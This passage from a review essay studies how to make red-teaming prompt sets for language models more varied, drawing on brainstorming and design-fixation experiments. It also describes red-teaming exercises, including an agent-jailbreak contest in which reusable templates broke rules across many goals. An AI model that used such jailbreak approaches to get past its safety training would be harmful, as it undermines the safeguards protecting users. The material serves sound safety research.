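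PIPETTE's results are stronger evidence for variety. Its collections were the largest, with 8,299 attacks for Qwen and 2,112 for Llama, and they gave the best defence in all four setups, so a large collection is evidently not harmful in itself. The Qwen copies trained on it also completed about 59% of ordinary tasks, so they hadn't become safe by giving up on tasks. But PIPETTE's tool differed from the others in more than its reward. It worked on twelve tasks at each step, with six attempts at each, while the others worked on four, with 16 or 32 attempts at each. Its collection may have protected the model better partly because it was spread more evenly over the practice tasks. He, Wang and colleagues say they haven't established that narrow coverage is the only cause.

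### Varied training data and unfamiliar attacks

Other studies support this. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) trained a generator to write varied, effective attacks, and found that models given safety training on its prompts resisted attacks from other automated methods. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 papers on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and found that new attacks largely combined techniques from older ones. They could explain unseen attacks better as they catalogued more techniques. Training on varied combinations of these techniques made models considerably more robust to unseen attacks. The researchers conclude that covering more techniques matters and that adding data alone is not enough.

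A defender trained against a narrow range of attacks seems to stay vulnerable to other kinds. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), the study whose loss of diversity Tava set out to reproduce, trained an attacker and a defender against each other. The attacker settled on a few ways of framing its requests, and the defender then struggled with jailbreaks of a different kind. The researchers think the narrow attacks may be the reason, but they didn't test this by training a defender on more varied attacks.

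Diversity may also help a generator find failures. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) rewarded an attacking model for producing attacks that were far from a set of reference attacks in embedding distance. The attacker became slightly less successful at the kinds of goal it had trained on and more successful at unfamiliar ones. This is a point in favour of embedding distance, despite its flaws. But with some settings the reward made training collapse, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

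### What creativity scores predict

Psychologists have spent much longer asking whether their scores predict anything. Torrance tested schoolchildren and followed them into adulthood, and Beaty and Johnson describe the results as perhaps the most compelling long-term evidence for tests of divergent thinking. Children with high scores reported significantly more creative accomplishments decades later, and a follow-up after 50 years again found that the scores predicted achievement.

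Beaty and Johnson name three groups of critics (Barbot, Besançon and Lubart; Dietrich; and Zeng, Proctor and Salvendy) who question how useful the tests are, or whether they measure a general ability that carries over from one field to another. The average correlation of 0.27 with other creativity-related measures, which Haase and colleagues cite, corresponds to only about 7% of the variation between people.

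Unreliable scores may account for some of this weakness. Beaty and Johnson report that the number of uses a person thinks of for one object often correlates at only 0.3 to 0.4 with the number for another, although other studies found 0.57 to 0.71. Noise of this kind limits what a score can predict. If r is the correlation between two equivalent versions of a test, then:

Highest correlation to expect between one version and any outcome = √r

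A test with a reliability (r) of 0.35 can't correlate with another measure above about 0.59, however good the idea behind the test. The same kind of limit applies to diversity scores for prompt sets. If two samples from the same generator get very different scores, the score can't predict much about the resulting defence. A team can check this by splitting a set in half at random and scoring both halves.

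Torrance's method of checking scores against later outcomes carries over well to adversarial prompts, but his evidence doesn't, because it concerns people and their careers. The evidence also comes from children who had little reason to game the test, whereas a generator trained on its own score is rewarded for any trick that raises it. A red team can run the check without waiting 50 years for the outcome. It can draw several sets of equal size from one large pool of successful prompts, some with high diversity scores and some with low ones, keeping prompt lengths and the mix of tasks similar. It can then train a few copies of the model on each set and attack all the copies with prompts from a source that contributed nothing to the pool. If the copies trained on high-scoring sets don't resist these attacks better than the others, the team should look for another score.

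## Organising people: working alone, together or in turns

A team that trusts its diversity score can use it to compare ways of getting prompts, and the easiest thing to change is how its people work. Four red-teamers can talk round a table, write in separate rooms, or do some of each. Psychologists have compared these arrangements since 1958, mostly with students and harmless topics. Red teams use all of them, but there is very little evidence on which produces the most varied prompts.

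### The right baseline for a group

Alex Osborn, an advertising executive, made brainstorming popular in the 1950s. He wanted people in a group to produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, improve on what others had said and hold back criticism. As Diehl and Stroebe recount in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (1987), he claimed that the average person can think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

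A fair test of this claim compares an interactive group with a nominal group, which has the same number of people working alone for the same length of time. Comparing the interactive group with a single person would prove little, because four people will nearly always have more ideas than one, even if they ignore each other. Researchers pool the nominal group's ideas and count each one once, since people who work alone often think of the same things and adding up their separate lists would give too high a total. The pooled total shows what the group would produce if talking neither helped nor hindered its members.

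Suppose the four people in the invented example worked alone and covered 7, 6, 5 and 4 categories. Some of these overlap, so the nominal group covers 13 categories, not 22. An interactive group of four that covered nine categories would do better than any of the individuals, but would cover four fewer than the nominal group.

Rarefaction, used earlier to compare prompt sets of different sizes, can also average over all the nominal groups of four that could be drawn from a larger number of people working alone. The result then doesn't depend on who is assigned to which group. If eight people work alone, a nominal group of four drawn at random has a 50% chance of covering a category that only one of the eight used, a 79% chance if two used it and a 93% chance if three did. Adding up these chances over all categories gives the average number of categories a nominal group covers, which can be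 compared with the average for interactive groups of four.

Taylor, Berry and Block ran the first test of Osborn's claim at Yale in 1958. Twelve groups of four men and 48 men on their own worked on the same three problems in 12-minute sessions, all following Osborn's rules. The researchers then randomly sorted the 48 men who had worked alone into twelve nominal groups of four. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the real ones.

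Diehl and Stroebe listed 22 experiments of this kind. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the other four found no difference. Those four all used groups of two, although one other experiment with pairs did find that nominal groups produced more. The results for quality were less clear. Nominal groups scored higher in all six studies that added up quality ratings, but such totals favour long lists. Average quality, the number of good ideas and the number of rare ideas showed no consistent pattern.

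### Why groups that talk lose ideas

People in a group may leave the work to others (free riding), keep ideas to themselves for fear of what others will think, or lose ideas while they wait for a turn to speak (production blocking). Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to see how much each of these matters, giving participants 15 minutes for each topic.

To test free riding, they asked 48 schoolboys how to improve relations between Germans and foreign "guest workers". They told some of the boys that each person's ideas would be assessed separately, and others that only the pooled ideas of four people would be assessed. Separate assessment should have removed the temptation to free ride. It raised output from 24 ideas to 32 in interactive groups, and from 65 to 84 in nominal groups, whose members worked alone, but it did not narrow the gap between the two kinds of group. Whether people worked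 alone or together accounted for 83% of the variation in the number of ideas, and the type of assessment for 8%.

In the experiment on fear, 36 students worked alone. Some believed that judges were listening behind a one-way mirror, or that psychology classes would watch a video of them. Averaged over four topics, these students produced about 26 ideas each, compared with about 47 for students who expected no audience. Fear can suppress ideas, but the experiment doesn't show that fear explains the loss in groups.

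The next experiment combined all these conditions, with 64 students. Diehl and Stroebe reasoned that if group members already feared one another's judgment, an outside audience should reduce their output less than that of people working alone. Among those who expected individual assessment, an audience reduced the output of nominal groups from 102 ideas to 66, and of interactive groups from about 53 to 40. These two reductions did not differ statistically significantly, but with only two groups in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Across all conditions, nominal groups produced about twice as many ideas as interactive groups.

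The last experiment tested the effect of waiting to speak. Sixty students worked in groups of four, some round a table and the rest in separate rooms. In three of the conditions, each room had a panel of lights that showed who was speaking. Some students had to stay silent while another person's light was on, and others could ignore the lights.

| Arrangement | Had to wait for others | Could hear others | Ideas per four people |
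|---|---|---|---|
| Round a table | Yes | Yes | 56 |
| Separate rooms, lights and earphones | Yes | Yes | 38 |
| Separate rooms, lights only | Yes | No | 46 |
| Separate rooms, lights to be ignored | No | No | 103 |
| Separate rooms, no lights | No | No | 106 |

Having to wait cut output by about half, even when people couldn't hear each other. Among the students who had to wait, hearing the others made no significant difference. Groups round a table talked for only 73% of the session, so they didn't simply run out of time. Each figure is an average of only three groups, but the gap is very large. *Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking on the Performance of Brainstorming Groups* (1992), a thesis with 171 students in groups of three, also found that groups produced significantly more ideas with less blocking. Outside evaluation did no significant harm in that study.

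A 1991 meta-analysis by Mullen, Johnson and Salas confirmed that interactive groups lose both quantity and quality compared with the same number of people working alone. The losses were greater when the groups were larger, when an experimenter was present, and when people spoke into a tape recorder instead of writing. Mullen and his co-authors thought this pattern pointed to social causes and hardly at all to waiting for a turn to speak. Stroebe and Diehl argued that a meta-analysis of a few similar studies couldn't support that conclusion. Byron quotes the meta-analysis's verdict that the popularity of brainstorming is "unequivocally and substantively misguided", but argues that most organisations misuse the method.

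Waiting seems to interfere with the search for ideas itself. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx (2003), in *Production blocking and idea generation*, imposed delays on people working alone at computer terminals. Long delays disrupted the way people organised their search, and unpredictable delays reduced their flexibility. One plausible reason is that ideas come in runs. Someone who has thought of one pretext set in a hospital may quickly think of two more, unless a pause breaks the run. Someone who has to keep checking whether it is their turn may also have less attention for finding a new theme.

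Red-teamers usually type, so they don't block one another if each has their own keyboard, though they do if they share one screen. A slow target model could similarly block even someone working alone, by making them wait for each answer, often for an unpredictable time. This is only an inference from the experiments at computer terminals, but letting people write their next prompt while the last one runs would be an easy precaution.

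### What other people's ideas can add

Removing the wait also lets researchers test whether other people's ideas help. *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups* (2010), a review of three decades of research, concludes that exchanging ideas can stimulate new ones, and that this may raise both quantity and quality once blocking is gone. It also reports that people have more original ideas when they explore a category deeply. A red team that explored categories this way might produce rarer prompts without adding any categories.

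Groups usually avoid waiting by exchanging ideas in writing, on slips of paper that people pass round or put in the middle of the table. Paulus, Baruah and Kenworthy (2018), in *Enhancing Collaborative Ideation in Organizations*, cite several studies in which groups that did this produced more ideas than nominal groups. In their own short workshop session, writing yielded twice as many ideas as talking. Electronic exchange also works well for large groups. Groups of eight or more tend to produce more ideas than smaller ones, whereas in talking groups, pairs produce the most ideas per person. However, people can ignore what others post on a screen, so a high total doesn't prove that they used each other's ideas.

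Most of these results are counts of ideas, but a red team cares at least as much about how many kinds of ideas there are. *Exposure to Ideas, Evaluation Apprehension, and Incubation Intervals in Collaborative Idea Generation* (Zhou, Zhai and colleagues, 2019) measured both. It analysed 80 pairs of students who used a messaging app for 20 minutes to suggest ways to improve their university. In half the pairs, the partners could see each other's messages as they arrived but couldn't otherwise communicate. In the other half, the partners worked separately and the researchers combined their lists afterwards. Half the pairs in each group also expected other participants to evaluate their ideas. Two scorers sorted all the ideas into 30 categories.

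| | Saw partner's ideas | Did not see them |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas, no evaluation expected | 29.9 | 36.1 |
| Ideas, evaluation expected | 22.0 | 20.1 |
| Categories, average of both | 12.6 | 14.1 |

Pairs who saw each other's ideas covered about 11% fewer categories. Zhou and colleagues suspect fixation, in which people stay close to ideas they have just seen. These pairs also had about 8% fewer ideas on average, which may explain part of the drop, since shorter lists tend to contain fewer categories. Expecting evaluation led to a larger drop, from an average of 15.1 categories to 11.7. Neither condition changed how novel the ideas were.

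Participants in the experiment didn't have to wait their turn, so it shows that sharing ideas can reduce variety even without production blocking. This is consistent with the studies of written exchange, because a group can produce more ideas in fewer categories. But a red team that wants to cover many categories has good reason to delay sharing until everyone has written down their own ideas.

### Alone first, then together

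In 1987, Diehl and Stroebe recommended that people develop their ideas alone and then meet to discuss and evaluate them. The nominal group technique, which *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) traces to Delbecq and others, also has people generate ideas independently before any discussion. The name is confusing because people in a nominal group, unlike those using the technique, never meet.

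*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) proposes a version in which each person first works privately with a language model. Before the group sees the pooled ideas, the model removes names, puts the ideas into a standard format and clusters near-duplicates while keeping unusual features. Anonymity should reduce the fear of judgement and the influence of senior colleagues. The paper cites a 2010 study by Girotra and others as part of the evidence that people can do better by working alone and then together than by interacting throughout. That study was about the quality of the best idea, which matters to a company that will launch only one product and to a red team looking for a model's worst weakness.

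Working alone again after a shared session may also help. Paulus and colleagues report a considerable benefit from this solitary time, when people can follow up associations they had no time for in the group. So far, studies have shown the advantage of alternating only for written exchange in short sessions, and nobody knows the best balance of solitary and shared time. Breaks helped writers in one study, but not people using an electronic system. Zhou and colleagues found that breaks reduced the harm from seeing others' ideas, perhaps because people had time to forget them.

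Groups are less reliable at choosing which ideas to keep. People tend to prefer feasible ideas to original ones, and Paulus and colleagues cite evidence that groups with many ideas select less original ideas. Most organisations have to choose, because developing an idea costs money. A red team can often avoid this choice by running every distinct prompt, and use its meetings to work out why some succeeded.

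### How red teams have organised people

Feffer and colleagues found that published red-teaming exercises ranged from live events in one room to small online tasks that people did in their own time, and from thirty minutes of work to two weeks. They kept the format fixed in their own simulations, so their results don't show whether people should work together.

An early exercise at Anthropic was close to a very large nominal group. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 US crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. In each task, a worker held five conversations with a model, usually on five different topics, and wrote a short plan before each attack. The workers produced 38,961 attacks.

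About 50 of the 324 people wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, an average of about 620 each, compared with fewer than 30 each for everyone else. By the effective number used earlier for categories, the 324 people were equivalent to about 77 equally active writers. Contributions to Adversarial Nibbler were even more uneven, with one entrant supplying 37% of the submissions.

Most workers in the exercise earned a fixed amount per task, which probably contributed to repetition because they could earn more per hour by working faster. Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers used a template that asked for an insulting word for a given group, starting with a given letter. By changing the group and the letter, they could produce many attacks with hardly any thought.

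The collection also had gaps that more of the same work might not have filled, since working alone keeps people from copying one another but doesn't give them knowledge that none of them has. When Anthropic's staff tested the models informally, they found successful role-play attacks of a type missing from the dataset. None of the crowdworkers' attacks tested the models' ability to write code. Ganguli and colleagues think that more domain experts, or a hint in the instructions, might have produced attacks of this kind.

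Prize contests reward speed and volume too. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long public contest to make AI agents break their rules. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, or about 900 each, and over 62,000 of these attempts succeeded. The organisers divided $171,800 among prizes for the total number of successes, for speed and for being first to break a model, and ranked contestants on leaderboards.

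Many of the successful attacks were nearly identical texts aimed at different goals. The researchers linked attacks with an embedding similarity above 0.9 and found clusters that each covered at least five goals and two models. A single template worked on 58% of the goals with one model and on 50% and 45% with two others, so a contestant who had found such a template had a strong reason to reuse it. The contest offered all its prizes at once, so we can't tell from its results which of them encouraged reuse. A prize for the first success in a new category would at least make repetition less profitable.

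Some red-teaming exercises use teams. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three public exercises. The first enrolled 457 US residents online to attack a meal planner, a travel adviser and a film guide. For the second, held at a security conference, the organisers drew on the 30 highest scorers and split the red-teamers into two teams. The third combined online and in-person work across nine Asia-Pacific countries and languages. The conference teams differed from the online crowd in skill, targets and instructions, so comparing their results wouldn't show the effect of teamwork. Choosing people by score may also favour those who repeat whatever works.

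Companies often divide red teaming among colleagues. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or closely related work, in teams of four to about fifty. One described daily meetings where the team decides who will attack which part of the system. Another belongs to a team of four at a social media company, where each member monitors a different set of keywords. This division should reduce duplication, but the team's discussions never went beyond the assigned keywords, so all four members could miss the same problems.

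Employers can also discourage people from finding too much. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees said that managers became furious and ordered the team to stop its attacks because they wanted the defenders to win. A person who annoys a manager may have to live with the consequences for years, much longer than the 15 minutes that fear of judgement lasts in a laboratory.

### A plan for one session

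None of these exercises randomly assigned people to work alone or together against the same target, so the plan below, for four to eight people, relies mostly on experiments with other tasks. No controlled experiment has tested any of its steps on adversarial prompts. "Seen in red teaming" means that an exercise used the step or ran into the problem it addresses.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Put together people with different knowledge, including some who know the subject of the test | Seen in red teaming: Ganguli and colleagues suspected that a lack of experts left gaps. Effect untested |
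| Have everyone write alone for 20 minutes, each with their own keyboard | Inferred from other tasks: Diehl and Stroebe |
| Let people write new prompts while earlier ones run | Inferred from other tasks: Nijstad and colleagues |
| Promise not to rank people or judge their prompts during the session | Inferred from other tasks: Zhou and colleagues, though the evidence on evaluation is mixed |
| Pool the prompts without names, merge duplicates and sort the rest into categories, but keep the full record for estimating what is missing | Inferred from other tasks: *Innovating with Generative AI* |
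| Show everyone the pool and have them add to it in writing | Inferred from other tasks: Paulus and colleagues |
| Take a short break, then write alone again | Inferred from other tasks: Paulus and colleagues |
| Run every distinct prompt, then meet to discuss the results and divide up the categories that are still empty | Dividing the work seen in red teaming: Ren and colleagues. Effect untested. The rest inferred from other tasks |
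| Limit how many prompts from one person go into the final set, and don't pay by the prompt | Problem seen in red teaming: Ganguli and colleagues. Remedy untested |

People who spend hours on disturbing material may need contact with others as well as time to work alone. Ganguli and colleagues gave the people who reviewed their transcripts a shared chat channel, partly for mutual support. Writers could have one too, as long as they don't share their prompts there until the pool opens. A team that has only half an hour should spend it writing alone and pool the results afterwards, since that step has by far the most experimental support.

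## Instructions, examples and fixation

The person who writes the instructions for a session often adds a few sample attacks to show what the team wants. These examples make a vague task concrete, but they can also cause fixation, where people write attacks similar to the ones they have just seen.

### Copying the flaws

In 1991, Jansson and Smith reported the first experiments on fixation in engineering design. Students and professional designers had to invent products such as a spill-proof disposable cup and a measuring cup for blind people, and some of them saw an example before they started. Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993) write in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task* that designers who had seen an example used its features more often than those who hadn't, even when a feature didn't suit the purpose and they had been told to avoid it. The example measuring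 cup also lacked an important part, an overflow device, and people who had seen it tended to leave that out too.

Red-teamers could leave out what the examples leave out in the same way. If every sample attack in the instructions is a single message, they may not think of attacks that build up over a long conversation.

Smith and colleagues tested whether people also copy examples when they have no practical problem to solve. They gave students 20 minutes to draw new creatures for an imaginary planet. Some students first spent 90 seconds looking at three example creatures, all with four legs, antennae and a tail. On average, each of these features appeared in 24% of the creatures these students drew, compared with 11% for students who had seen no examples. Both groups drew about three creatures each, so counting ideas would not have revealed the effect. The effect was not significantly weaker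 when students did 23 minutes of other work between seeing the examples and drawing.

The students might have assumed they were supposed to imitate the examples. To check this, the researchers gave an extra instruction to some students in a new group.

| Group | Average share of creatures with each example feature |
|---|---|
| No examples | 16% |
| Examples only | 25% |
| Examples, with a request for ideas as different as possible | 33% |
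| Examples, with a request for similar ideas | 44% |

Asking for different ideas didn't reduce imitation. With 20 students in each group, the rise from 25% to 33% could easily be chance, but the students who tried to be different still imitated the examples more than students who had seen none. Those who tried to imitate did so even more, which suggests that the "examples only" group hadn't been trying to imitate. Smith and colleagues think the examples stayed active in memory and made it harder to think of other ideas.

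Experts also fixate on examples. In *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception in Engineering Design*, Linsey, Tseng and colleagues tested people at a workshop for engineering academics, most of whom taught or studied design. They had 45 minutes to think of ways to shell peanuts quickly in places without electricity. Twelve saw an example, a petrol-powered press that crushed the shells but left them mixed with the nuts. These twelve had fewer ideas than the nine who saw no example, and more of their designs ran on petrol. They were only partly aware of the example's influence, so asking red-teamers whether the examples they saw affected them is probably a poor check for fixation.

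Ideas from colleagues can have the same effect. *Collaborative fixation* (Kohn and Smith, 2010) reports three experiments on this. In one, described in Mequoda's *Think Individually First, Then Brainstorm*, each participant exchanged messages with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers and sent between one and twenty typical ideas from the most common categories. People who received many of these ideas covered fewer categories, and their own ideas were less novel, but they didn't produce significantly fewer ideas in total. They explored the categories they had seen in more depth and neglected the rest.

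*Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) combined 43 design studies and found that people who saw examples produced more ideas related to those examples and covered fewer categories, but their ideas were more novel. This may be because examples lead people to explore a few kinds of idea thoroughly enough to get past the obvious ones. If so, examples are much more useful to a red team that wants unusual variants of a known attack than to one that wants new kinds of attack.

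### Conformity or used-up ideas

So far, the natural explanation is conformity, in which people unconsciously make their ideas resemble the examples. But examples could also reduce the number of new ideas because they already include some that people would have had on their own. Suppose someone working without examples would think of ten categories, four of which appear in the examples. If she sees the examples and avoids repeating them, she has six left, even though her thinking is as broad as before.

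The difference matters to a red team because the sample prompts usually end up in the final set. If the examples only used up ideas, the team still has all ten categories, four from the samples and six from the writer. If conformity also made the writer miss three of those six, the team has seven. A fair comparison therefore adds the samples to both the set written with them and the set written without them before counting categories.

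Perttula and Liikkanen (2006), in *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation*, tried to separate the two explanations. They asked sixteen engineering students to design devices that water house plants while the owner is away, and gave half of them four examples that worked on different principles. If students conformed, those principles should have appeared more often in their designs than in the designs of students who hadn't seen the examples.

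| | Saw examples | Saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per person | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| Categories per person | 12.9 | 13.0 |
| "New" categories per person | 6.0 | 13.0 |

(The number of categories can exceed the number of ideas because each design has several parts, such as a water source and a way to regulate the flow.)

The principles in the examples were about equally common in both groups, so Perttula and Liikkanen concluded that the examples had used up ideas rather than caused conformity. The apparent halving of new categories, however, comes from how they counted. They excluded every category that matched an example for students who had seen the examples, but not for the other students, who used the same principles about as often. Excluding these categories for both groups would probably remove most of the gap. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that these four examples reduced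 variety, although with eight students in each group it could have missed a moderate effect.

Other results are hard to explain without conformity. In *Conceptual priming in a generative problem-solving task* (Marsh, Bink and Hicks, 1999), the examples' shared features all related to hostility, and people gave their own creations hostile features that none of the examples had. An example can't use up an idea it doesn't contain, so people must have absorbed the theme.

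In *The effect of explicit instructions in idea generation studies*, Vasconcelos, Neroni and Crilly asked engineering students how growing children could avoid needing a series of ever larger bicycles. In the first of two rounds, five groups saw a sketch of a bicycle with swappable parts, and a sixth group saw no example. Students without the example averaged 2.4 ideas, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 in the other groups. Most of the difference was in solutions other than bicycles, of which the groups that saw the example had 2 to 7 per group, compared with 27 in the group that didn't. They had nearly as many bicycle ideas (31 to 36, compared with 40), although those were the only ideas the example could have used up.

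This may be weaker evidence for conformity than it looks, because the example may have worked partly by showing students how to present their ideas. Students who hadn't seen it described many ideas in words alone, which is quicker than sketching. The sketch may also have steered those who saw it towards things that are easy to draw and away from ideas such as a bicycle rental scheme. Long, polished sample prompts could have a similar effect on a red team, because people might then spend their time polishing their own.

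The five groups that saw the bicycle also had different instructions, from a strict ban on using its features to an order to use them. Students under the ban copied about as few details as students with no instruction or no example. Encouragement to copy raised the number of copied features from about 0.15 per idea to between 1.0 and 1.4. So these students, unlike those who drew creatures, copied few details unless asked to. They still mostly stuck to bicycles, whatever the instruction.

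Both explanations are probably right some of the time. Of the two, only conformity reduces the variety of a red team's prompts, and it seems to affect the general kind of idea at least as much as the details.

### Better individuals, narrower groups

People who look for inspiration online choose their own examples, but those who search for the same thing mostly find the same ones. Oppenheimer and Patterson (2025), in *Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine*, gave 244 students three minutes to list uses for an umbrella or a shield. About half could use Google, which did not yet add AI-generated answers to its results. A search for uses of an umbrella led to a page with ten suggestions, while a search for uses of a shield gave only two.

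With Google, students listed an average of 9.7 uses for an umbrella, compared with 7.8 without it. For the shield, Google made no significant difference (5.9 uses with it, 6.5 without). The researchers then drew 10,000 random nominal groups of each size from 1 to 20 and counted the distinct uses in each group's pooled list. For umbrellas, groups of up to eight had more distinct uses with Google, but groups of nine or more had more without it. For shields, groups without Google had more distinct uses at every size.

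Many of the students with Google had found the same page. Thirteen of the 68 who listed uses for an umbrella began with the same three uses in the same order, and eight others shared a different first three. Thirty-one umbrella uses appeared on only one person's list each, and 20 of those came from the smaller group without Google. A use listed by a student without Google was nearly three times as likely to be one that nobody else had listed.

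A short calculation shows how a tool can help every individual and still harm the group. Let pᵢ be the chance that one person lists idea i. Then:

Average ideas from one person = Σ pᵢ

Average distinct ideas from k people = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

The first sum increases equally whether a tool makes a common idea or a rare one more likely. The second increases little if nearly every group already has the idea. Suppose there are 90 possible ideas. Without a search engine, each person has a 40% chance of listing each of ten obvious ideas and a 5% chance of listing each of the other 80. A search page shows the ten obvious ideas and ten more, and people who read it have a 40% chance of listing each of those twenty. They have less time for the remaining 70, so the chance of listing each of those falls to 3%.

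| People | Distinct ideas without search | Distinct ideas with search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 10.1 |
| 4 | 23.5 | 25.4 |
| 8 | 36.8 | 34.8 |
| 20 | 61.3 | 51.9 |

In this invented case, search stops helping at seven people. The number depends on how many ideas the page shows and how much it distracts people from their own ideas, so a red team shouldn't treat the nine in the umbrella experiment, which used one object and a three-minute task, as a general limit.

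The general pattern is better supported than the number. Oppenheimer and Patterson reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 297 people had listed up to five uses for a brick, a nail, a paper clip and a safety pin. Five coders each sorted the answers in their own way, and one found 22 kinds of use for a nail where another found 158. In all 20 combinations of coder and object, groups without Google came to outperform groups with Google as group size increased. The 20 analyses cover the same people, so they aren't independent experiments, but they show that the result doesn't depend on how finely the coders divided the ideas. The results for quality are weaker because the two people who rated the ideas for umbrellas and shields disagreed too much.

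The sample attacks in a red team's instructions are like a page of search results that everyone has to read. Going by these findings, they might do no harm in a team of four, but in a public contest with hundreds of entrants they could easily remove more variety than they add. The same goes for a popular online collection of known jailbreaks, which entrants may well consult even if the organisers don't mention it.

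### Forty-five versions of the instructions

Feffer and colleagues have made the most direct study of red-teaming instructions. They collected 228 exercises and methods and identified 13 dimensions on which the instructions vary. Four concern the text of the instructions: how specific the topic is, how long the text is, whether it gives examples and whether it defines harm. The other nine are the expertise required, the target, the rules of conduct, the red-teamer's role, how success is judged, the format for reports, the limits on time or attempts, whether people work at the same time, and the incentives.

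Instructions for people usually open with an objective and often list things they must not do, while instructions for models usually assign a role, such as expert red-teamer, and often add that no ethical limits apply.

To measure the effect of the instructions' text, Feffer and colleagues took five real sets of instructions for human red-teamers, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set to ask for each of three kinds of harm (physical, psychological or harm to people's autonomy) at each of three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The broadest level named only the kind of harm, the middle level named a subtype, and the narrowest added one specific harm.

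The same model then acted as the red-teamer and wrote 100 prompts from each version. An automated method refined them against each of five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Another model scored the targets' answers from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. After technical failures, 20,812 attacks remained, and the table gives the share of these that succeeded.

| Instructions | Attacks that succeeded |
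|---|---|
| Broad, middle or narrow description of the harm | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium or long text | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| With examples, without examples | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm, without one | 15.1%, 18.7% |

The effect of detail varied by kind of harm. The success rate fell steadily as the description of physical harm or harm to autonomy became narrower. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. Against one well-guarded target, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions asked broadly for physical harm, but only about 5% did when the instructions were more specific. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe harm led to prompts that the target refused.

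They also estimate that changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. A low success rate may therefore reflect the instructions nearly as much as the model. They argue that readers must know what the red-teamers were asked to do in order to interpret a published rate.

The result for examples is less secure than it looks because the examples and definitions came with the five original texts, whereas the researchers assigned the kind of harm and the level of detail themselves. The overall success rate of about 17% implies that roughly two of the five texts had examples. The comparison between 21.7% and 14.4% is therefore between two texts and three others, which also differed in many other ways. Running thousands of attacks doesn't make up for having only five texts, and although the same patterns appeared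 when a leading commercial model replaced the attacker or the target, that test used the same five. A better test would use all five texts both with and without examples.

Models may also respond to instructions differently from people. The attacking model refused to take part when its step-by-step reasoning was on, so the researchers left it off. They suggest that a formal definition of harm may have made the model more likely to hold back, while an example gave it a pattern to follow. A definition is unlikely to deter a person who has agreed to do red teaming, and they may need one to know what counts as relevant.

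Above all, the researchers measured success but not variety. Examples could easily lead a model to imitate a working attack, so that it succeeds more often but tries fewer approaches. Fixation research suggests this, but nobody has checked it for adversarial prompts. Feffer and colleagues offer their attacks to researchers on request, so someone could test it without running new attacks, by sorting the existing prompts into categories and comparing the versions with and without examples.

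### What to put in the instructions

For now, a person writing instructions has to rely mainly on experiments with other tasks. Examples are probably worth including if the aim is to get working attacks from people who have never written one, but it makes sense to let people start without them if the aim is to cover many categories.

Examples can then come later, once people have written down their own ideas. Perttula and Liikkanen report an earlier experiment in which people who saw examples at the start covered fewer new categories than those who saw them after twenty minutes, though the real difference may be smaller if the categories were counted in the same way. Linsey and colleagues cite a study by Tseng and others in which hints from seemingly unrelated fields helped only people who had already started on the problem. It is less clear that a break can undo fixation. According to Mequoda,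 five minutes on an unrelated task was enough in one of Kohn and Smith's experiments, but 23 minutes of drawing toys or creatures wasn't enough in work by Smith and colleagues.

A few very different examples seem safer than many similar ones. Fixation was clear when the examples shared three features or came from the most common categories, and hard to detect when the examples worked on different principles. Unusual examples may even help. *How minimal executive feedback influences creative idea generation* (Ezzat, Camarda and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments in which people thought of ways to drop an egg from ten metres without breaking it. People who first saw an unusual solution had more original ideas, while those who saw a typical one had fewer and less original ideas. For a red team, this would mean leaving the best-known attacks out of the examples, since people are likely to think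 of them anyway, and adding them to the prompt set afterwards.

Another option is to list categories and give no finished examples. Linsey and colleagues gave ten of their academics the petrol-powered press with a list of energy sources, some analogies and other aids. This group reused less of the press than the group that saw only the press, and seemed to consider more energy sources, although the evidence for that is weak. A list of harm topics or general approaches could work similarly, as long as it has room for ideas that don't fit.

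Asking people to "be creative" is easy but doesn't reliably help. Feffer and colleagues cite research going back to 1957 in which the request helped, and a later study in which its effect depended on what else the instructions required. It evidently doesn't stop people from fixating on examples, because Vasconcelos and colleagues asked all their students to be creative and most of those who saw an example bicycle still designed bicycles.

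Specific feedback may work better. In the egg task, about 81% of people's solutions normally fall into three categories: cushioning the landing, slowing the fall and protecting the egg. Ezzat and colleagues had an experimenter reply by chat to each idea. Students who got only a neutral acknowledgement had 4.7 ideas outside those three categories. Those who got "search for another path" after a common idea and "continue in this path" after an unusual one had 6.8. Swapping the two replies reduced the number to 2.8. In a second experiment, students who read "search for another path" after every idea did no better than students who always read "continue in this path", so the request helped only when students could tell from it which ideas were common.

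The groups had only 20 students each, and the improvement from 4.7 to 6.8 barely reached statistical significance. Still, a red team could easily try this with a program that sorts prompts as people write them and alerts a writer when a category is full. The alert should be about the category and not the quality of the prompt, because students in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues covered fewer categories when they expected others to evaluate their ideas.

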